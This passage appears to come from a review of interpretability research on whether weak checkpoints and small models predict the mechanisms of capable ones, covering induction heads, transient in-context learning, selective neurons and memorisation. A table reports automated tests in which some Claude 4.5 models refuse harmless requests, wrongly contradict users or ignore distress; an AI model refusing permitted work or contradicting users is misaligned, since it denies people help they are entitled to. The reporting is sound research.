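The choice of method can affect which circuit a researcher finds more than the choice of task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for the same task, the circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 when they used one method on two different tasks. A researcher who applies one method to a weak and a capable model could therefore find substantial overlap even if the models solve the task differently.

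This weakens some of the evidence for continuity more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues used a scoring method from the same family and reported that the components in their circuits became more like the final set as training continued. General-purpose components could explain that result. The claim that the name-completion algorithm was stable has better support, because the researchers tested what particular groups of heads did at each step.

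The 79% figure for arithmetic also depends on more than overlap, because Nikankin and colleagues required each shared neuron to follow the same rule at both checkpoints and measured how much the shared neurons contributed to correct answers. Repeating the measurement with neurons from the wrong operator would be a useful further check. The important neurons for any two operators overlapped by 54% on average, so neurons from the final model's multiplication circuit might also account for a fair amount of subtraction early in training.

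Consistency is especially hard to interpret in a weak model. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that its circuits were most consistent across examples during the first 32 billion tokens. On addition and the science questions, the model's accuracy was near chance then and stayed there for most of training, so the recurring components can't have been a working mechanism for those tasks.

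Overlap also doesn't show whether a component helps or harms, because Tigges and colleagues ranked connections by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. A head that supports the wrong name early in training and the right name later could appear in both circuits and count as evidence of continuity, even though its effect had reversed.

Dahiya and Blondin used a stricter comparison for their copying heads, replacing the outputs of 200 other sets of heads in the same way. These sets came from the same layers and were matched for how much they attended to the names and how strongly they affected the output. In the released Pythia-160M, replacing the copying heads improved the logit difference by 1.09, while none of the matched sets improved it by more than 0.06. In the retrained 160M model, the copying heads improved it by 0.319 and the best matched set by 0.316, so the evidence for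 singling out the copying heads is much weaker there.

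## Early structures that are later outgrown

The heads that made early Pythia models prefer the wrong name had a different effect later in training. Other structures that stand out in weak checkpoints have also turned out to be temporary stages. Such a structure may help a later mechanism form (a stepping stone), survive in the finished model after it is no longer needed (a remnant), or do both. Researchers can test for a remnant by removing the structure from the finished model. To test for a stepping stone, they have to prevent the structure from forming and see whether training still succeeds, which few studies have done.

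### From single words to word pairs

Early in training, a language model mostly predicts common words, whatever text comes before them. It then starts to use the preceding word, predicting "you" after "thank", for example, and later uses the preceding two, three or four words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found this order in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The order held for transformers and for two other kinds of network, which suggests that this form of simplicity bias comes largely from the task of predicting text.

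They compared each model's predictions with how often words and short word sequences occur in its training text. These statistics overlap, which can make the phases look more separate or more similar than they are. For example, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that models move closer to word-pair frequencies while they are still learning single-word frequencies, mainly because the two are related. Michaelov and colleagues therefore also fitted all the main influences at once:

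log probability of a word ≈ *a* × log(its frequency) + *b* × log(its probability given the previous four words) + *c* × (its similarity in meaning to the context) + constant

The weight *a* rises first, then falls as *b* rises. When *a* peaks, the formula explains 86% to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. Later it explains less, especially for the largest models, but still at least half. Even late in training, the models give common words more probability than the preceding four words justify, and small models do this more than large ones.

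Michaelov and colleagues varied the type of network, but they only observed its predictions, so the fate of the early rule remains open.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the weights in a language model that produce bigram predictions, which are predictions of the next word based only on the current one. They froze the model's weights and trained a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork would match bigram predictions with few weights. About 10 million weights were enough in every model, regardless of its size. In Pythia-1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding weights had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

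This subnetwork was easiest to extract around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions most resembled bigrams. The best correlation for a subnetwork of 500,000 weights was about 0.949 at that point and 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that training may partly repurpose these weights for subtler predictions, making the bigram information harder to separate out.

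The finished model still depends on its bigram subnetwork, the weights that predict the next word from the current word alone. When Chang and Bergen removed these weights, the model could only repeat a single common word, while removing equally many random weights from the same layers had almost no effect. This looks most like the model reusing an early structure, though the weights may matter for something other than bigram prediction. The search for the subnetwork, which learns a mask that selects the weights to keep, can also partly create the behaviour it is looking for. Masks produced fairly good bigram predictions even from untrained networks, particularly ones given a trained model's embeddings. But the correlations with bigram predictions were lower in untrained networks, and the damage from removing the weights makes it unlikely that the subnetwork is only an artefact of the search.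 Nobody has yet tested whether a model could learn well without passing through the bigram stage.

### How induction heads work

Induction, the ability that Howe forecast from an early component, goes beyond fixed word statistics because it uses patterns in the text at hand. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use the opening of a Harry Potter novel as an example. After the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the model handles the next "Mrs" in three steps:

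1. At the position of "Dursley", a previous-token head has already stored the information that the word before it was "Mrs".
2. At the new "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with that information and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" towards the output, which raises its logit.

The same steps work for a random sequence that wasn't in the model's training data. They also cause mistakes. As induction heads formed, the model became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because it predicted "Dursley" again.

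Induction is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads appeared, and then stayed roughly constant.

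Two interventions support a causal link. A head finds a position by means of its key, a list of numbers describing what is there. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix neighbouring keys:

new key at position *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1

In one intervention, attention heads mix each token's key with the previous token's key in a learned proportion. This replaces the previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can perform induction. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, which they normally don't, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The other intervention removed induction heads from small models. In those without MLP blocks, this eliminated nearly all in-context learning, even at the end of training.

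For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mostly correlational evidence. They acknowledge that their case is stronger for the moment when induction heads form than for the end of training, because the mechanism could change while the in-context learning score stays the same.

### Heads that change role

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that induction heads matter much less for another kind of in-context learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task. For instance, the prompt might list words with their opposites and end with a word whose opposite the model has to supply. Function-vector heads seem to carry a summary of the task. To find them, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for one task, then insert that average into a prompt with shuffled answers:

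function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the inserted output − probability without it

Yin and Steinhardt ablated both types of head in 12 fully trained models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads often behave somewhat like induction heads, so the researchers had to separate the two carefully. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy on these tasks about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more, even when they spared the strongest induction heads.

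The findings conflict with the earlier ones largely because in-context learning was measured differently. On the measure used by Olsson and colleagues, induction heads usually mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. A researcher could therefore correctly identify the mechanism behind one kind of in-context learning and wrongly expect it to explain the other.

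Yin and Steinhardt then followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which later declined. No head went from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction is a stepping stone and that some heads stop performing it once they learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. These heads may instead still perform induction alongside other work, which would also lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too. But some of those heads never had high induction scores, which is also a problem for the stepping-stone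 explanation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that only some of the influential heads in GPT-J, an older language model, behaved like induction heads on random repeated text.

The ablations show what the heads do in the finished models, but the change of role has only been observed. Yin and Steinhardt leave the decisive experiment, removing induction heads during training, to future work. Some heads may also begin to summarise tasks before this shows in their scores. The score depends on the model producing the right answer, so a useful summary would score poorly if later layers could not yet use it.

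Other heads in the model still perform induction at the end of training. For the heads that change role, it is unclear whether the new mechanism uses the induction rule or only reuses the same heads. Someone who labelled one of these heads at step 1,000 would have correctly described what it did then but misjudged its eventual importance.

### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose an early ability that seems more general than what follows. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a character to label. Some of the eight always showed the same character as the final one, so the network could look up its label in the sequence. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead.

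To test for lookup, the researchers gave the characters new labels that the network could only get from the sequence. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and then declined while the training loss continued to fall, which is roughly the reverse of grokking. Earlier researchers had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy peaked, so they missed the decline. Making the network deeper did not prevent the decline, and using more characters only slowed it. Penalising large weights seemed to preserve lookup.

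Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer network. They found that the network eventually remembered which label belonged to a character but could use that memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the sequence, so its strategy was not pure memorisation. They used altered sequences to tell the strategies apart. In the table below, character A had label 24 during training and B had label 25.

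| Test | Examples in the sequence | Question | Lookup answers | Memory answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A–24, B–25 | A | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | A–0, B–1 | A | 0 | A guess |
| Label without its character | C–24, D–25 | A | A guess | 24 |
| Swapped labels | A–25, B–24 | A | 25 | 24 |

On swapped labels, the network mostly used lookup early in training but eventually always used memory. Both strategies rely on second-layer heads that copy a label from the sequence to the output. For lookup, the first layer links each label to the character before it, as a previous-token head does, while for memory, first-layer heads mainly attend to their own position.

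The researchers confirmed this by swapping weights between checkpoints. When they put the finished network's second layer into earlier checkpoints, all but the very earliest behaved almost as before. When they held the first layer fixed at one checkpoint and let the second layer continue to change, the network's strategy stayed the same. The network therefore replaced lookup because its first layer no longer supported it, but reused lookup's copying mechanism.

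Lookup was not a necessary step towards the memory strategy, because networks also learned the memory strategy from sequences on which lookup could not work. Learning the memory strategy seems mainly to help networks learn lookup, rather than the reverse. Networks learned very slowly on data that required lookup, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up using the memory strategy. A half-trained second layer from a network that had never used lookup also helped, but layers from very early or late in training did not.

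Singh and colleagues describe the interaction with a small mathematical model:

loss = (*E*₁ + *μ*) × *E*₂ + *α* × ‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖²

where *E*₁ = ‖**a**\* ⊗ **b**\* ⊗ **c**\* − **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖² and *E*₂ = ‖**d**\* ⊗ **b**\* ⊗ **c**\* − **d** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖²

Each bold letter is a list of numbers the model has to learn, and a star marks its correct value. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the next, so a strategy works only when all its parts are right. *E*₁ is the error of lookup, and *E*₂ is the error of the memory strategy. Both strategies use **b** and **c**, which stand for the second layer. Lookup also needs **a**, and the memory strategy also needs **d**, a longer list that takes more time to learn. The last term penalizes keeping both **a** and **d**.

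Lookup develops first because **a** is shorter. But if *μ* is above zero, the loss reaches zero only when the memory strategy is perfect and **a** has disappeared. If *μ* is zero, a perfect lookup strategy also brings the loss to zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't require replacing it.

This suggested a way to make lookup last. In the original task, the matching example showed the same character in different handwriting, which probably made lookup less accurate. When the researchers used the same image in both places, lookup persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, but that test is less conclusive because lookup fades more slowly there anyway.

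### Neurons that recognise one class

Class-selective neurons seemed promising to interpretability researchers because they are easy to describe. For example, if a neuron responds mostly to pictures of cats, it is tempting to call it a cat detector and assume that the network uses it to recognise cats. Researchers measure this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

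where *m*₁ is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and *m*₂ is its average response to all the others. A neuron that responds with 6 to cats and 2 to everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Ablating selective neurons can't show whether a network had to learn them, since other neurons may serve the same function. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a penalty for selectivity to the training loss. In one image network, this reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of 20 while reducing accuracy by only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity instead made both networks perform worse.

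Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, investigated why networks learn these neurons at all. In ResNet-50, a larger image network, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers, just before the output. Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more harm early in training than later. The researchers then applied a strong penalty for selectivity to these layers at different points in training.

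| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start, for 60 epochs | Clearly lower, with no recovery |
| From the start, for four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |
| From any of epochs 1 to 5 onwards | Close to normal |

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the early rise in selectivity is crucial for successful training and that the selectivity left in the early and middle layers is a remnant of that rise. They speculate that the network starts out close to linear, so its layers all learn similar crude shortcuts before they specialise. They found that representations in early and late layers were unusually similar at first, but did not test whether this similarity caused the selectivity.

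Their evidence that the finished network doesn't need these neurons is fairly strong. Their evidence that the neurons serve as a stepping stone is weaker, because the network recovered once the researchers removed the penalty. It may, however, have gone through the selective stage later. A strong penalty at the start could also disrupt learning in other ways. A milder one made little difference in ResNet-50, and the networks that improved in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments had a penalty throughout training. A network may need some selectivity early on, but it doesn't seem to need as much as it normally develops.

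Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case to argue that researchers should check interpretations across training. Their description of selective neurons as damaging to performance fits only some of the results, since in several networks the neurons were merely unnecessary. In terms of the four fates, the early shortcut in these layers seems to have been largely replaced, though some selectivity remained. The last layers kept their selective neurons, and ablating them remained harmful throughout training.

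### What the weak checkpoint could have shown

Ablating parts of a weak checkpoint shows only what the model relies on at that point in training, but this can still prevent some mistakes. Even in the first epochs, removing the most selective neurons from ResNet-50's early and middle layers did less harm than removing random ones. A researcher with only an early checkpoint could therefore have found that these selective neurons were less important than they looked, but not that most of their selectivity would soon disappear.

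The training data can also help us forecast that a language model will move beyond bigram predictions, because we can measure how much better longer word sequences predict the next word than pairs do. This measurement doesn't show whether the bigram mechanism will become part of a better one.

The results of the character experiments are harder to forecast. Networks learned lookup first whether the matching images were identical or only showed the same character, but lookup lasted only when they were identical. A researcher who found a working lookup mechanism in an early checkpoint could not have predicted from that alone whether it would last. They would also have needed to recognise that a memory strategy was possible and work out which strategy would eventually give the lower loss.

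A researcher could test whether an early structure is a stepping stone by continuing training from the weak checkpoint with that structure suppressed, then comparing the result with an ordinary run and with a run that suppresses an unrelated structure of similar size. The researcher wouldn't need to know the final mechanism in advance, but would have to train a capable model for comparison, and could then interpret that model directly.

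## Comparing models of different sizes and repeated runs

Researchers who can't continue training a weak checkpoint can often still compare a small finished model with a much larger one. The two models share no weights, so they can match only in their behavior or in the algorithm they use. The comparison is easiest to interpret when both models learned from the same data.

### The same fine-tuning data at three sizes

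The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3, a family of open models, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all on the same examples. Fine-tuning is further training, in this case on prompts paired with good responses, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant.

The training examples come from many datasets, and *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports accidental correlations in the combined collection. For instance, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to a formally worded question about language by writing code. Formal wording is a shortcut here because it often accompanies requests for code in the training data but doesn't determine whether the user wants code.

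To measure how strongly a model had learned such a correlation, the researchers added the cue to ordinary prompts and calculated

effect = rate of the behaviour with the cue − rate without it

They compared the three sizes on three correlations:

- Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to very short replies.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code with no introductory sentence.
- A maths problem with a character's backstory led to a particular format of solution.

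All three models had learned these correlations. The 8B model showed them most consistently, but the effects didn't follow a clear pattern with size. Someone who found one of these shortcuts in the 8B model would have been right to expect it in a model about fifty times the size.

This comparison covers only three habits, and none of them makes an answer wrong by itself. Murray and colleagues used the 8B model as their main testbed. If they chose these habits because they were clear in the 8B model, that could partly explain why it shows them most consistently. They measured only the models' responses, so the same habit could depend on different mechanisms in models of different sizes.

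Other experiments by Murray and colleagues suggest that the data matters more than model size. About 250 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, and the responses reject the premise. Tülu 3 also rejects true premises in the same format, denying for example that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these prompts, or added prompts with true premises and helpful answers, the models rejected fewer true premises. The added prompts are conflict examples because they have the same format but call for the opposite response.

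Another check is to run the same test on a model trained on different data. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a Tülu 3 dataset that calls for brief answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B's answers changed little.

A smaller model from the same company is a less dependable guide to a larger one when outsiders don't know whether the two share fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues ran an automated search for several kinds of inappropriate behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. The table shows the proportion of the search's prompts that triggered each behaviour.

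| Behaviour | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| Focusing on the task and ignoring other needs, such as distress | 12% | 91% | 39% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% |

Haiku is the least capable of the three models and Opus the most. Haiku would have been a good guide to Sonnet's refusals but a poor guide to Opus's, and there was little sign in Haiku that Sonnet would ignore distress.

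### Kinds of mistake within a model family

Small and large models may also make similar kinds of mistake more generally. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) gave about 15,000 maths problems to small models from the Qwen and Llama families. They had another language model label the reasoning errors in each wrong answer, then grouped similar labels into types. This gave each model a profile of how common each type of error was. They also built profiles for a large model from each family and compared the rankings of error types. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two models' error types had exactly the same order from most to least common.

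| Small models | Large model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.84 |
| Three Qwen models combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.91 |
| Three Llama models combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 |
| Three Llama models combined | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.46 |
| Three Qwen models combined | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.43 |

The last two rows control for types of error that are probably common to every model because certain steps in mathematics are hard. If these shared errors explained the whole match, small Llama models would predict Qwen's errors about as well as small Qwen models do. The labels seem fairly reliable, because the labelling model agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

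However, a profile describes proportions without identifying particular mistakes. Suppose a small model makes 400 errors, 100 in algebra, and a large model makes 40, 10 in algebra. Algebra accounts for a quarter of the errors in both profiles, even though the large model has overcome most of the small model's failures. The large model's 10 algebra errors may even be on problems the small model got right. To show that the large model still uses the small model's rule, researchers would have to predict its answers to individual problems.

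Wu and colleagues suggest that models in a family make similar errors because they share an architecture, a training procedure and a way of dividing text into tokens, but they did not test this. There is some evidence that the similarity extends to internal computation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. The method perturbs both models and checks whether their internal representations can still be told apart. On the name-completion task, Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2 models of different sizes grouped together, as did Pythia models. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that the name-completion algorithm was similar across Pythia sizes.

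### A heuristic that size does not remove

Larger models do better on many tasks, so they might also rely less on crude heuristics, such as predicting words that are related in meaning to the text so far. This heuristic is usually sensible, but it can favour a sentence that makes no sense. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences in which a car was given a parking ticket by "the explorer" or by "the brake". The first is odd but possible, while the second is impossible, even though brakes have more to do with cars than explorers do.

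The researchers measured accuracy as how often a model gave the possible sentence a higher probability, using 154 English sentence pairs of each kind. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights at 20 points in training. When relatedness didn't favour the impossible sentence so strongly, accuracy generally rose during training, and the largest models finished with the best scores. One of these easier pairs had a cure discovered by either "the doctor" or "the stamp".

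On pairs like the explorer and the brake, no Pythia model rose above chance at any point. The larger models became slightly worse, if anything, as training continued. Other families showed similar results, with the three smallest BLOOM models, for example, doing better than the versions with 3 and 7 billion weights.

A large model that does well on the easier pairs may therefore still depend on relatedness, and the harder pairs reveal this because they are conflict examples. A researcher who found this heuristic in a tiny Pythia model would have been right to expect it in the largest one. A separate analysis of many models found that relatedness still had an effect after accounting for word frequency and how typical the events were.

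Michaelov and colleagues tested only models trained to predict text, not models fine-tuned as assistants. The probabilities these models assign measure how likely each sentence is as text, which isn't quite the same as judging whether the event it describes is possible. An assistant could correctly answer whether a brake can issue a parking ticket and still tend to choose related words when it writes.

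### Addition in small and large models

Researchers can compare the algorithms models use for addition as well as their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path produces a rough estimate of about 92. The other computes the answer's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 picks out 95.

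This closely resembles what Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, where some neurons favour answers in a certain range and others answers with a certain last digit. Different companies trained the two models, so the similarity may come from the task. Decimal notation makes the last digit easy to calculate, and a rough estimate is useful in many contexts besides exact sums.

The small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, by adding angles on several circles, is less similar. No single circle is enough to determine the answer. A last digit can also be thought of as one of ten points on a circle. Someone who had studied only the small network might have predicted that a language model would combine several partial clues, some of which repeat at regular intervals. But they would have had no reason to predict a special role for tens, because a network that adds modulo 113 is never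 given decimal digits.

The small network performs its own task almost perfectly, so it isn't a weak model in the sense used here. The difference between it and Haiku therefore reflects the task and the training data at least as much as size. Size can matter too, since widening a small network can switch it from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm.

The account of Haiku also depends on the method behind it. Anthropic's researchers traced Haiku's computation through a simplified substitute for parts of the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that circuits found with such methods may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose. The match between Haiku and Llama3-8B is more convincing because the two teams used different methods.

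### Forecasting what a large model memorises

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, which is a concern if a passage contains someone's personal details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which passages Pythia-12B would memorise, using smaller, fully trained models or earlier checkpoints of the 12B model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

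They scored each forecast in two ways:

precision = passages memorised by both models / passages memorised by the predictor

recall = passages memorised by both models / passages memorised by the finished 12B model

The table also gives the approximate compute needed to train each predictor, as a share of the compute needed to train the 12B model. These shares are based on the usual estimate that training compute is proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens.

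| Predictor | Share of training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B checkpoint | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

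The last checkpoint gave the best forecast, with much higher recall than any smaller finished model, but reaching it took most of the training compute. Smaller finished models had higher recall than checkpoints that took similar compute, with about the same or slightly lower precision. This comparison is approximate because the checkpoint analysis covered just the first 23 million passages, which even the earliest checkpoint had seen.

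A smaller, fully trained model is a better guide to the finished model than an early version of the same network, because the finished model memorises many passages late in training, even ones it saw near the beginning. The smaller model has less room to store what it sees, but it has been through the whole training run.

Because precision is high, a passage that the 70M model has memorised has almost certainly been memorised by the 12B model too. But recall is low. The 70M model misses about four in five of the passages that the 12B model memorises, so finding that it hasn't memorised a passage is little reassurance about the larger model. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using small models to show that a sensitive passage is safe.

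### What small models leave out

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation that could account for this asymmetry. They analyse an idealised network that has room for *N* features and learns a mixture of tasks. Each feature reduces the network's average error by an amount they call its utility:

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters for that task

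They prove that the best network of a given size keeps the *N* features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

| Feature | Utility | Smallest network that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.95 | 1 feature |
| Common task, second | 0.24 | 2 features |
| Common task, third | 0.11 | 3 features |
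| Common task, fourth | 0.06 | 4 features |
| Rare task, first | 0.05 | 5 features |
| Common task, fifth | 0.04 | 6 features |

A network that can represent only four features uses all four for the common task, and further training doesn't change this. In simulations, a small network briefly learned something about a rare task each time an example appeared, then lost it when training returned to common tasks. Larger networks retained more between examples and could build on it.

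To test the idea in language models, the researchers trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Interpreting a small model would therefore reveal little about rare or complex shortcuts, which may include some ways of exploiting a flawed reward.

In this theory, a larger network keeps everything the smaller one has and adds to it. If language models behaved like this, anything researchers found in a small model would also be present in a larger one. But Huang and colleagues assume that the tasks share no features and that no two rules compete to answer the same question, so the theory doesn't cover cases where a better rule replaces a shortcut.

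A small model may also perform badly because researchers chose poor training settings, such as the size of each training step. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are much more sensitive to these choices than large ones. When they picked settings at random, 7.9% of models with 4 million weights came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of models with 134 million. They had to try about 256 combinations of settings at each size before they could use the small models to predict accurately how loss falls with scale. Someone who trains a single small model with a larger model's settings may therefore mistake the effects of bad settings for effects of size.

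### How much repeated runs differ

Most of these comparisons use one model of each size. But models of the same size can differ if they start from different random weights or see the training data in a different order. Before attributing a difference to size, researchers need to know how much repeated runs of the same model differ.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined repeated runs of text classifiers fine-tuned on the same data. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions:

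mixed weights = (1 − *t*) × weights of model A + *t* × weights of model B

where *t* goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models probably found closely related solutions. If it rises sharply in the middle, the solutions are more distinct. On each of three tasks, the models formed separate clusters, with low loss between models in the same cluster and high barriers between clusters.

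The clusters also used different shortcuts. One task was to decide how two sentences relate in meaning, for example whether the first implies the second. On unfamiliar data, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order, while another relied on heuristics about sentence structure. Someone who interpreted a model from the first cluster would have predicted the wrong shortcut for a model from the second, even though both models had the same size and training data.

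Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this on a larger scale with 270 small transformers, using 15 runs for each combination of settings. The models had to decide whether strings of brackets were valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. A third rule, based only on the first bracket, is right for every valid training string but only half of the invalid ones.

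| String | Where it appears | Equal numbers | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Training | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| (() | Training | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
|)(() | Conflict test | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| ))(( | Conflict test | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. On the conflict examples, most followed either the equal-numbers rule or the nesting rule, and the random seed influenced which one. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, but the two-layer networks tended more towards nesting.

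A few one-layer networks classified the conflict examples by the first bracket, even though they can't have relied on that rule for ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar inputs. Several other one-layer networks seemed to use the rule on conflict examples temporarily during training.

Variation of this kind limits how accurate any forecast can be. Suppose that 60% of a large model's runs would learn one rule and 40% would learn another, and that a small model's runs split in the same way. The chance that one small run and one large run learn the same rule is then

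0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A forecast based on a single small run would be barely better than a coin toss, even though size makes no difference here. With many small runs, a researcher could identify the more common rule and always predict it, which would be right 60% of the time. To do better, they would need information about the particular large run.

A network's internal structure can help predict which rule it will follow. In some of the bracket networks, certain attention heads detected positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. Networks that had these heads on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on conflict examples. But when Li and colleagues ablated the heads, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, so a head could be a useful sign of the rule without implementing it. A researcher could discover such a sign only by comparing many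 runs.

### What stays the same between runs

Some features of training vary much less. Trott examined previous-token heads in nine runs at each of four Pythia sizes. In almost every case, the heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more. In the 14M model, for example, the strongest head was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Larger models tended to develop these heads slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous word rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

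Trott also correlated the growth of these heads between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for two runs of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Comparisons of size need the same-size runs as a control, and the difference between the two averages suggests that size has a small effect beyond the variation between runs. But any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will be highly correlated, so the correlations are better evidence of when the heads develop than of what they do. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions.

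*PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This is consistent with the results on brackets, because average performance and the timing of common components can be stable even if runs follow different rules on unusual inputs. Runs can differ in this way because training data that fits both rules does little to favour either.

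Repeated runs are mostly available for small models. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who worked on both the classifier and the bracket studies, says researchers rarely get to examine more than one run of a large model. She also says much research ignores random variation between runs.

Given this variation, some of the earlier comparisons are more convincing than others. All three Tülu 3 models learned all three correlations, which would be an unlikely coincidence if learning them depended heavily on the random seed. But Murray and colleagues had only one model of each size, so the 8B model's greater consistency could be due to chance. The gap between 0.9 within a model family and 0.45 between families is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.79) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.84) might disappear with retraining.

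### Whether better models are easier to interpret

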